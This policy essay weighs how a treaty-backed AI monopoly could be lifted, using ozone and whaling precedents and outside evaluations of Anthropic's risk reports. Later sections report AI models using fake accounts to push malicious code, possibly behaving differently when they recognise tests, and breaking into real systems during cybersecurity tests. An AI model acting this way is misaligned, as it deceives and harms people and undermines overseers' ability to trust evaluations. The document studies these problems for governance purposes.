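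In 2015, after six years of discussion, the Parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment on HFCs. They adopted it in Kigali on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night, and it took effect at the start of 2019. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all Parties have met their first targets. The Ozone Secretariat expected that without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions would rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

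The adjustment procedure did little to shorten the time opponents needed to change their minds. The Parties settled the HCFC adjustment in a single week, about half a year after receiving the proposals, but governments had raised the idea of faster HCFC cuts around 2001. The change therefore took about six years to win acceptance, nearly as long as the seven years for the HFC amendment. The adjustment procedure did save time afterwards, since the HCFC schedule bound every Party in 2008, whereas 23 Parties still had no HFC obligations ten years after Kigali.

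### Rival explanations of the Protocol's success

The Protocol has nearly eliminated the chemicals it was designed to control, but that success does not show that other treaties should copy its procedure. At least four other things helped, and most of them were present at the same time.

The availability of substitutes probably mattered most. Governments moved quickly on CFCs once industry could replace them, and slowly on methyl bromide, which many growers said they could not replace. The Parties used the same procedure for both chemicals, so the procedure cannot explain the difference. The Parties still set a deadline for methyl bromide, but because good substitutes were lacking, they granted exemptions on a larger scale than they ever did for CFCs after 1996.

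A limit is easier to negotiate and enforce when there are few producers. The 2007 HCFC talks depended heavily on China, whose agreement brought a large share of world production under the new schedule. Concentration also gave China the power to demand funding. In the methyl bromide dispute, the pressure for exemptions came from farmers, who far outnumber the pesticide's makers, so the number of producers alone would have been a misleading guide to the resistance.

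Support from industry is harder to separate from the procedure. In 2007 Norway's delegation credited the Protocol with sending industry credible signals, and China's said that continued success depended on the support of key industries. Companies that expect stricter limits have a reason to develop substitutes and then welcome a ban on the old product. To that extent, regular reviews help create the support that makes the next adjustment possible. But a company may also back limits because it already has a better product to sell, and in that case the procedure deserves less credit.

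The role of money was clearest when it ran short. Duval reports that by October 1994 the Multilateral Fund had received $216 million of the $393 million governments had pledged for 1991 to 1994, and had paid out only $25 million. India threatened to leave the treaty. Two years later China estimated that converting its refrigerator factories would cost $260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more help. Meanwhile, its planners were aiming for a 30 per cent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. The adjustments bound India and China throughout, so legal obligation alone was evidently not enough. Russia's acceptance of the 2007 schedule without access to the fund is a partial counterexample, although agreeing to a limit costs less than meeting it.

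Meetings that adopted both an adjustment and an amendment provide the best evidence about the procedure itself, because the same governments negotiated both in the same week, with the same experts and the same prospects of funding. The London adjustments bound every Party after eight months. The London Amendment took 25 months to enter into force, and only 65 Parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. The 1997 adjustments took effect in under nine months, but a decade later 34 of the 191 Parties had still not ratified that year's amendment. It took until 2014 for every Party to ratify all four amendments of the 1990s.

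The comparison is imperfect because amendments usually add new chemicals and so impose more on governments. Some late ratifiers were probably small countries that had few lawyers and used little of the chemicals, so that their delay did not harm the ozone layer. Even so, the differences are large and recur from meeting to meeting. Making changes binding without ratification saves years and obligates every Party, though it cannot guarantee compliance.

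The evidence that scheduled reviews help is weaker. The Parties tightened the CFC limits in 1990 and 1992, both years when the treaty required them to review the schedule, and the stated goal of the 1992 review was to accelerate it. They might have acted anyway, since the scientific findings were becoming more worrying and substitutes were improving. The reviews at least ensured that supporters of stricter limits did not first have to persuade opponents to discuss the subject.

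No adjustment is known to have needed a two-thirds vote, so the record contains almost no evidence about that rule. In 2007 China, the main opponent, gave way after receiving money and a later baseline. The possibility of losing a vote may have made China more willing to settle, but the concessions are enough to explain its change of position.

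## Using expert advice and a supermajority to lift a restriction

A supermajority rule favours whatever is already in force. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol need two-thirds of the votes to tighten a limit, so just over a third can block the change and let companies go on making the chemical under the existing limit. Certification would instead lift a ban. If it followed the same procedure, just over a third of governments could keep the ban in place and protect the AI monopoly from its critics.

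### An automatic cut with a way out

The 1987 Protocol required a supermajority to adjust its limits and also to stop a scheduled cut in CFCs. Under the original Article 2(4), which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, the 50 per cent cut would begin in July 1998 unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, together accounting for two-thirds of all CFC consumption, cancelled it. CFC production would therefore fall even if the Parties could not agree.

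The consumption test made cancellation harder still. Suppose three-quarters of the Parties, with 60 per cent of consumption, agreed on a change. They could have cut CFCs further under the original Article 2(9), which required only half of consumption, but they could not have cancelled the 50 per cent cut, because that required two-thirds.

Negotiators can thus choose what happens if they deadlock, at least for a step they define in advance. The Protocol's negotiators attached a cancellation clause only to the 50 per cent cut, and not to the earlier 20 per cent cut, probably because they knew least about whether the deepest and most distant step would be necessary or affordable. The Parties never tested the clause, because in 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. Article 2(4) is good evidence that governments will sign such a clause, but nobody knows how well it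 would have worked in a real dispute.

Article 2(11) of the Protocol lets any Party acting alone adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires, but no Party may adopt laxer ones. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, a government that opposed certification could still ban frontier AI on its own territory, although this would not protect its people from an accident elsewhere.

### The HCFC exceptions of 2018

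Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions", so an adjustment need not be a reduction. The Parties used this in Quito in 2018 to add the exceptions for fire protection, rocket engines and burns treatment. UNEP's *Annex I*, the text of the adjustment, gives Article 5 Parties the same exceptions from 2030.

The adjustment loosened the restriction slightly, because it permitted uses that would have ended under the earlier text. When the EPA wrote the change into American rules in 2020, it put the permission for fire equipment among the provisions that grant an exemption or relieve a restriction.

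As usual, the Parties took expert advice and then made a political decision. In the decision adopting the change, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, they also asked TEAP to report in 2023 and 2027 on stocks, recycling and alternatives. They encouraged the development of replacements for the rocket and burns uses so that these could end too. The Parties had planned for this possibility in 2007, when they agreed to consider essential-use exemptions by 2015.

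If the Parties had failed to agree in Quito, the stricter rule would have applied in January 2020. Supporters of the exceptions therefore had the same disadvantage as anyone trying to lift a ban. They probably succeeded because the quantities were tiny and the exceptions threatened nobody's interests. The holder of a monopoly on frontier AI would have far more to defend.

### The whaling ban that outlasted its review

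The closest precedent for a disputed decision to lift a restriction is the moratorium on commercial whaling, which governments adopted in 1982 with a promise to review it and have never lifted. The International Whaling Commission, where each member government has one vote, sets whaling limits. Under its founding treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), most decisions require a simple majority, but changing the Schedule, the binding annex that contains the catch limits, requires three-quarters of the members voting. Changes must be based on scientific findings, and a government that objects in time is not bound by them.

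Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018), the moratorium, sets commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The Commission promised to keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice and, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess its effects and consider other limits. The paragraph has no rule for what happens if members still disagree after the assessment, so the limits stay at zero until three-quarters of those voting agree to change them. If all 89 current members voted, a change would need 67 votes, so 23 members could block it.

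Another part of the Schedule shows how easily a review can lapse. The Commission was due to reconsider its Indian Ocean whale sanctuary in 2002. It extended the sanctuary that year without discussing whether to set another review date.

The Commission's scientists did produce a method for setting safe catch limits. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), its Scientific Committee spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, which allows for the poor quality of data on whales. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* described the main safeguards, which would bar hunters from taking any whales from a population below 54 per cent of its pre-hunting size and set quotas that let populations climb above 70 per cent of that size.

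In 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the procedure, as the American National Marine Fisheries Service noted, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its Kyoto meeting. Philip Hammond, who was British, resigned as the committee's chair. In his letter, he complained that the Commission had treated unanimous recommendations "with contempt", and he told The Independent that the Commission's reasons were political and had nothing to do with science.

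A year later, in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members welcomed the finished procedure but still did not use it, because they had agreed that an inspection system must come first to make sure whalers kept to their quotas. They then argued for more than a decade about how many international observers to send, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2007 they acknowledged an impasse.

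The International Whaling Commission considered one package that would have tied agreement on inspections to lifting the ban in paragraph 10(e). Without such a link, whaling countries could accept every condition and still have no assurance that the ban would end. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by stating that exclusivity ends, with no further vote, once the consortium's members certify that a fixed list of conditions has been met.

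Four votes show how the threshold works. IISD (2006), the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reported the first, and its *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) records the other three.

| Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the ban is no longer necessary, 2006 | 33 | 32 | 33 | Passed, but not binding |
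| Catch limits for healthy stocks, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 51 | Failed |
| New whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, 2018 | 39 | 25 | 48 | Failed |
| Renewable quotas for Indigenous hunts, 2018 | 58 | 7 | 49 | Passed |

The sanctuary vote is a useful comparison because the three-quarters rule blocked a new restriction that 61 per cent of voters supported. The rule favours existing arrangements, whether they restrict whaling or allow it.

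The threshold only partly explains why the ban has lasted. In 2006 a bare majority thought the ban unnecessary but could not end it. By 2018 most voting members opposed Japan's plan to set catch limits for stocks that the scientists judged healthy, so the plan would have failed under a simple majority too. Japan might have won a narrow majority if 16 members had not lost their votes over unpaid contributions, but nearly all of them would have had to support it. Japan also wanted future changes to the Schedule to need only a simple majority, and India suggested two-thirds as a compromise, but the Commission kept the existing threshold.

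The most recent attempt did not reach a vote. Antigua and Barbuda introduced a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales at the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, with Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean states as co-sponsors. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, which left the moratorium in place 40 years after it took effect (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

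Whaling countries could tolerate the deadlock partly because they had ways around the ban. Norway and Russia have maintained their objections, so the ban does not bind them. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s but hunted under permits for scientific research, and in 2019 it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If a treaty bound every member to an AI monopoly, as an adjustment binds every Party, members would have no lawful way around it except withdrawal. A long deadlock would then give governments a stronger reason to leave or cheat.

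### A veto over science, or a judgement about values

Supporters of whaling believe that politicians overruled scientists in imposing the moratorium. They made their case in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2006-1* (2006), the declaration that passed by one vote. The convention's stated purpose includes the orderly development of the whaling industry. They argued that the Commission had adopted the ban without advice from its scientists that conservation required it, and that the scientists had since agreed that many stocks were abundant enough for sustainable hunting. In their view, opponents used a temporary measure to rewrite the treaty and set a new condition each time the whalers met one.

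Opponents can reply that the scientists answered a narrower question than the one governments had to decide. A catch-limit procedure shows how many whales people can kill without depleting a population, but not whether they should kill whales for profit. The Commission's 2002 account lists differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling among the reasons for the ban, along with uncertainty about the stocks. In *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by Indigenous peoples, a position that no estimate of whale numbers could change.

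Some critics also questioned the science. In *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter replying to Hammond, Taylor argued that adopting the procedure would have been as political as rejecting it. Taylor wrote that outside scientists found the procedure almost impenetrable and that it could reduce minke whales, the one species still abundant, to unacceptable levels. Hammond stressed that adopting the procedure would not have committed the Commission to ending the ban, because governments had yet to debate humane killing and observers.

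Governments were entitled to decide on ethical grounds whether to keep the ban, and in 2018 most of those voting seem to have wanted it to stay. But they were acting under a treaty that requires a scientific basis and a paragraph that provides for a scientific review. A government that opposed all whaling therefore had a reason to keep asking for better data or stricter inspection, even though neither would have changed its vote. This was unfair to the whaling countries, which could not know what would satisfy their opponents, and it wasted years of the scientists' work.

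An AI treaty could reduce this problem by listing the grounds on which members may refuse certification. If members may refuse because they fear unemployment or a rival's military use of AI, the treaty should list those grounds alongside safety. Governments could still conceal their motives, but a panel would know which questions it could settle.

### How a second key changes the errors

Requiring a vote as well as an expert finding makes it harder to end a monopoly by mistake, but also harder to end it when that would be safe. As an invented example, suppose that ending the monopoly is safe in 300 of 1,000 possible situations. An expert panel approves 80 per cent of the safe cases and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. Governments then vote only on the approved cases, and pass 70 per cent of the safe ones and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones.

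| Who decides | Safe cases certified (of 300) | Unsafe cases certified (of 700) | Share of certified cases that are safe | Share of safe cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 240 | 70 | 77% | 20% |
| Panel, then vote | 168 | 28 | 86% | 44% |
| Panel, then a vote unrelated to safety | 144 | 42 | 77% | 52% |

The vote in the second row prevents 42 unsafe certifications and blocks 72 safe ones. It is worth having if wrongly ending the monopoly does more than about 1.7 times (72/42) as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Someone who expects a premature release to be catastrophic will readily accept that tradeoff, but someone who expects the consortium to abuse its power may not.

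If governments simply follow the panel, they pass all 310 cases it approves, and the vote adds nothing. In the last row of the table, they vote for reasons unrelated to safety and pass 60 per cent of safe and unsafe cases alike. Certified cases are then no more likely to be safe than under the panel alone, and over half of all safe cases are rejected. A vote makes certification more reliable only if governments know something the panel does not, or catch its mistakes. For example, they might have intelligence that a company outside the consortium is hiding accidents.

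A vote can also make certification less reliable. If the governments most eager to end the monopoly were those with the most reckless companies, they might approve 70 per cent of the unsafe cases but only 40 per cent of the safe ones. Then 66 per cent of certified cases would be safe, a smaller share than with the panel alone.

Frequent reviews help correct wrongful refusals, but they also give a dangerous proposal more chances to pass. If each review were independent of the last, a safe case would have a 44 per cent chance of failing one review but only a 9 per cent chance of failing three in a row. An unsafe case would have a 4 per cent chance of passing one review but an 18 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. Repetition would probably matter less in practice because, judging by the whaling votes, governments tend to hold the same position from one meeting to the next.

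### Three defaults for an AI monopoly

The default if governments reach no decision may matter more than the exact size of the majority. An AI monopoly could continue until governments certify that it should end, expire on a set date unless they renew it, or loosen in steps they can reverse.

If a meeting fails to reach a decision, the monopoly could continue by default, as the whaling moratorium does. A failed meeting would then not give any company the right to build frontier AI. But the governments that benefit from the consortium could keep it for decades with only a blocking minority, without showing that it was still necessary. They would also have little reason to help the panel finish its work.

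**The monopoly expires unless renewed.** Article 2(4) is a model for this because it fixes the date of a change in advance and requires a supermajority to stop it. The consortium's supporters would have to persuade other governments that the danger remained. The drawback is that a small group of governments could end the monopoly by withholding their votes, or demand concessions for them, even if every expert advised renewal.

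The earlier example shows how large this risk could be. The same panel would warn against ending the monopoly in 630 of the 700 unsafe cases and, wrongly, in 60 of the 300 safe ones. Suppose governments then renewed the monopoly in 80 per cent of the cases with a warning and let it expire in all the others. It would end in 196 unsafe cases, compared with 28 when ending it requires both a panel finding and a vote. In 126 of those 196 cases, the panel would have given a correct warning, but too few governments would have acted on it. But the monopoly would also continue in only 48 safe cases, compared with 132.

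The consortium's exclusive right could expire without opening frontier AI development to everyone. The right permits the consortium to do this work and bans everyone else from it, and a treaty could end the permission while keeping the ban. If renewal failed, nobody could develop frontier AI until governments agreed on what should follow. The consortium's supporters would then have as much reason to negotiate as its critics. However, a halt might be hard to enforce against the one institution with the equipment and staff to continue, and governments that relied on its systems might not want to enforce it.

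Governments could loosen the monopoly in reversible steps, such as licensing a few outside laboratories for two years, under inspection, or gradually raising the amount of computing power that outsiders may use. Each step would give the panel evidence about how outsiders behave, which it could not get under a complete ban. The 2018 HCFC adjustment has some of these features, since it names the permitted uses, keeps a cap on the quantity and schedules expert reports.

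The Whaling Commission's treatment of Indigenous hunts is a more developed example. Members used to fight over the quotas for these hunts each time the quotas expired. In 2018 they adopted a new rule. From 2026, the Commission extends each quota by six years at a time if three conditions hold. The scientists must advise that the hunt will not harm the stock, the hunting country must not ask for a change based on need, and the Commission must find that the country has met its reporting timetable and is continuing the hunt as before. Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina objected to automatic renewal, and the sponsors strengthened the safeguards before the vote. NOAA Fisheries (2024), the American fisheries agency, reported that the Commission used the rule for the first time that year and extended the quotas by consensus.

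A similar rule could keep an outside laboratory's licence in force as long as the panel found no harm and inspectors found no breach. Withdrawing a licence should be easier than granting one. If both required a two-thirds vote, a deadlock would keep every relaxation in place, even those that had gone badly. Having licences lapse unless the panel reported favourably would avoid this, but a late report could then shut down a safe laboratory.

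Steps that governments can reverse in law may still be irreversible in practice. If the consortium let outsiders run experiments on its own computers, it could cut off their access if something went wrong. Once outsiders had copied a model or learned a training method, the consortium could not undo that. The early steps should therefore give outsiders supervised access without handing over models or methods, even if this makes those steps a poorer test of how independent developers would behave.

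### Premature release and entrenched power

The main argument for continuing the monopoly until governments certify its end is that opening frontier AI too soon may be irreversible, because dangerous methods may spread beyond anyone's control. If governments mistakenly refuse to open it, they can vote again. A mistaken decision to lift the restriction on whaling would have been easier to reverse, because the Commission could have allowed a small hunt and stopped it if whale numbers fell.

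But governments can correct a mistaken refusal only while they can still control the consortium. A consortium with the world's only advanced AI might come to influence its members' intelligence services, economies and elections, or ignore a vote against it. The longer its exclusive right lasted, the more governments might depend on it. Delay could therefore also become irreversible, and a rule that always favours delay would not account for this danger.

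Governments could also remedy abuse of power without ending exclusivity, by replacing the consortium's managers, admitting outside inspectors, or dividing it into two facilities that check each other's work under the same safety rules. None of these remedies would give dangerous methods to the public, so they should need a smaller majority than certification does. If every remedy required two-thirds of the votes, the governments that benefited from the abuse could block them all.

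The best default probably changes with time. At first, when outsiders have no proven way to build frontier AI safely, the ban on them should continue through a deadlock, with fixed dates for expert review. Once the panel finds that some outsiders can work safely, reversible licences are better than waiting for a single vote to end the monopoly. The case for expiry is strongest if the consortium escapes its members' control or obstructs the review. By then, keeping the monopoly might be so harmful that wrongly ending it would be less than 1.7 times as bad. In the example above, requiring a vote does more harm than good below that ratio.

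## What experts would have to find before AI exclusivity could end

Researchers who propose international limits on AI have mostly written about the limits and very little about the evidence that would justify lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of that evidence. Finke assumes a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and raises the cap in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. The treaty includes no exclusive consortium, but its parties face the same problem of deciding when a restriction has achieved its purpose.

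Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke's discussion of the Montreal Protocol likewise covers withdrawal under Article 19 but omits the adjustment clause, the part that links expert assessments to changes in the limits.

### Finke's four criteria

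Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it cheaply or opponents try to obstruct it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** all parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

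The list follows Finke's order of importance, which depends on what governments believe. Finke assumes that they fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to raise economic growth substantially. If they feared AI more, they would be more willing to give up sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy would matter more if they expected more growth, because needless restrictions would then prevent more of it.

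| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
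| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

None of the conditions scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can check a date, but developers could spend the preceding months getting ready to race. Finke rates an absence of incidents "medium" for accuracy, which looks generous. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without them.

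The table lists an exclusive consortium as a reason to relax the limit, since a global project without competitors could balance safety against speed. But outsiders would stay under the original restrictions, and the project would still need conditions for lifting them, so creating a consortium postpones Finke's question.

Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke grades high for accuracy. Its grade for precedent is low, but might have been higher if Finke had considered the seven rounds of ozone adjustments. Those rounds are only a partial precedent, because the Parties used nearly all of them to tighten limits. The whaling moratorium is a discouraging precedent.

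### Finke's doubts about an expert council

Governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limit whenever it approved. Finke's main doubt concerns what to ask it. One option is a forecast of the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement would end once it no longer made much difference. (Finke's wording reverses this test, so that the agreement would end if it made people substantially safer.)

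Governments might reject the council's answer even if they trusted its competence. Some might worry more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping human control. Governments as a group might also be more or less cautious than the experts. A government that foresaw such a disagreement would regard the council as a threat to its sovereignty and might refuse to join.

Narrower questions would leave less room for this. The council could ask whether researchers had proved mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, whether a capable system had withstood determined attacks, or whether researchers could fully explain a system's outputs using concepts people understand. Finke describes all three without recommending any, and considers none sufficient alone. Many developers consider the mathematical proofs out of reach.

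Finke therefore proposes settling the conditions later. The restrictions would apply at once and last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to draft conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties would have to accept the draft, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If extraordinary events occurred, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

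Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention, which left limits on chemicals for later, but restricts AI from the start because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. Five years under the restrictions would also show how they affect safety research. The deadline is the weakness, because a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every draft and then refuse the extension, so the organisation's work might have no effect.

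### Findings for experts and decisions for governments

Certification raises some questions that experts can investigate and others on which they have no special authority. Most subjects involve both.

| Subject | What a panel could find | What governments would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | How often skilled attackers defeat them, and with how much effort | What failure rate is acceptable |
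| Monitoring | How large a secret training run inspectors would miss, and how soon they would notice a larger one | How much inspection states and companies should accept |
| Current models | Whether they can carry out a serious cyberattack or speed up AI research | Which abilities people outside the consortium should have |
| The consortium's conduct | Whether it has hidden accidents or disobeyed its members | Who should hold power over frontier AI |

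Suppose a panel finds that licensing ten outside laboratories would raise the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 to 1.5 per cent and cut the consortium's share of the world's frontier computing power from 100 to 60 per cent. Other experts could dispute either estimate, but computer science can't determine whether reducing the consortium's power is worth the extra risk. TEAP leaves a similar choice to governments when it compares refrigerants.

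The technical work can still involve value judgements, such as what counts as a serious accident, which attacks to try, and how long the attackers get. Governments should settle as much of this as they can before the panel has results, because afterwards each side will favour the definition that gives the answer it wants. They will also need a way to revise the definitions as AI changes, without letting the consortium do it alone.

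### Tonnes of gas and tests of behaviour

TEAP has an easier subject than experts assessing AI would. Governments report chemical use in tonnes. A company can try a substitute in one factory and measure its cost, leaks and energy use, and the substitute will be the same molecule ten years later. Scientists can also check government reports against measurements of the air, which is how they noticed the discrepancy in HFC-23 emissions. Even with reliable measurements to start from, TEAP's experts made mistakes, as with halons in aircraft.

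No comparable measure of AI safety exists. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who works at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, concludes that investigators should produce much more evidence before anyone talks about verifying safety claims.

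Rare failures are hard to exclude even with an honest test. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If people use the system a million times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Attackers also learn, so a safeguard that withstands testing may fail later. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers with a strong incentive spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a safeguard, and none got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

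Unlike refrigerants, AI models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test at Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. The test results fit both explanations, but the first would support certification and the second would undermine it.

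Evidence about monitoring outside developers would be closer to TEAP's, since chips, buildings and electricity are physical things that inspectors can measure. A panel could also test the inspectors by having a licensed laboratory try to hide a training run from them. But counting chips would not show what a model can do. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed limit on computing power as developers find better data and algorithms, so inspectors could confirm that everyone was obeying the limit while the models it permitted became more dangerous.

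### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a practical test of how much outside experts can establish. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the models it had by 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that strong hidden abilities are unlikely, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger. The company acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

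*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

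Before AI exclusivity could end, a panel would have to find that safeguards work and would keep working on the models that outsiders were likely to build next. Finding that current models were safe because they were weak would not be enough. Governments would have created the monopoly because they feared models more powerful than today's, and the finding would be out of date as soon as someone trained a stronger one. METR could not confirm that safeguards worked even for existing models at a company that had invited the review.

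The October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

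METR had far more access for two assessments that it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The concern behind that threshold is that AI will speed up research, including AI research. A model that does little harm by itself might help an outside laboratory build a far more dangerous one within months, so a certification panel would have to examine what current models could help others do as well as the harm they could do directly.

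More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

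METR had already separated the conclusion from the argument when it reviewed an earlier report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A certification panel should also be able to judge the two separately. If it could answer only yes or no, experts who thought outside development was probably safe but could not show it would have to overstate their confidence either way. A third answer, that the evidence is insufficient, should leave the ban in place and require the consortium to supply the missing evidence.

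### Experts who depend on the monopolist

TEAP can recruit engineers from companies that compete with each other. Under an AI monopoly, most people who had worked on the most advanced systems would be the consortium's current or former employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. A monopoly would make it hard to find people with both, and harder over time as outside researchers' experience became outdated.

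A panel assessing a single consortium would also have nothing to compare it with, and might mistake the consortium's habits for the limits of what is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When several developers take part, a reviewer who finds that one monitors its agents closely can ask why another does not.

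Some critics think outside evaluators are already too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

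METR's published criticisms show that an evaluator with such ties can still speak out. They do not fully answer Gyges, since METR has endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion about the level of risk each time, and nobody yet knows how the company would respond to a finding that it must stop. A treaty could give a panel authority through legal rights that the consortium could not revoke. Social ties would be harder to prevent, particularly if everyone in the field had trained at the same facility. The treaty could require panel members to disclose these ties, pay members from a fund the consortium does not control, and bar them from working for the consortium for several years afterwards.

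A panel would need the original records, because the consortium's summaries may leave out something that nobody there has noticed. In July 2026, for example, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

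The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by that model in March, it relied partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's reasoning, but it shows how long an incident can go unnoticed. A consortium that kept its models in a secure building would have no evidence from public use. The panel would have to choose its own tests, examine models without their usual safeguards, and question staff in private.

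**Dissent.** A TEAP task force must record minority views, and an AI panel needs that rule more because its members would often interpret ambiguous evidence. The consortium's staff also need a protected way to tell the panel that their managers are wrong. Under the secrecy rules in the MAGIC proposal, an employee who reported a failed safeguard to the panel might be committing a crime unless the treaty made an exception.

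**Replication.** A separate team should repeat the most important tests without knowing the first team's results. The panel could also measure the testers' skill by having someone hide flaws in a model. If the testers found all 20 planted flaws, the panel could be 95 per cent confident that they would find at least 86 per cent of similar ones. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find, so this figure would be an upper limit on confidence in the tests. A team repeating tests inside the facility would need its own computers and staff, because the consortium could indefinitely delay a team that had to ask for them.

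Publishing its evidence and methods would let outsiders judge the panel. Cotra argues that when evaluators explain theirs, scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. But details of a powerful model might help someone build one illegally, which would give an AI monopoly a better reason for secrecy than commercial competition does. The panel could publish its reasoning and a description of everything withheld, as METR does, and give governments' own technical experts the full evidence. An official independent of the consortium should decide what to withhold, because the consortium could otherwise hide evidence that its monopoly was no longer needed.

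### Two scientific bodies with no power to certify

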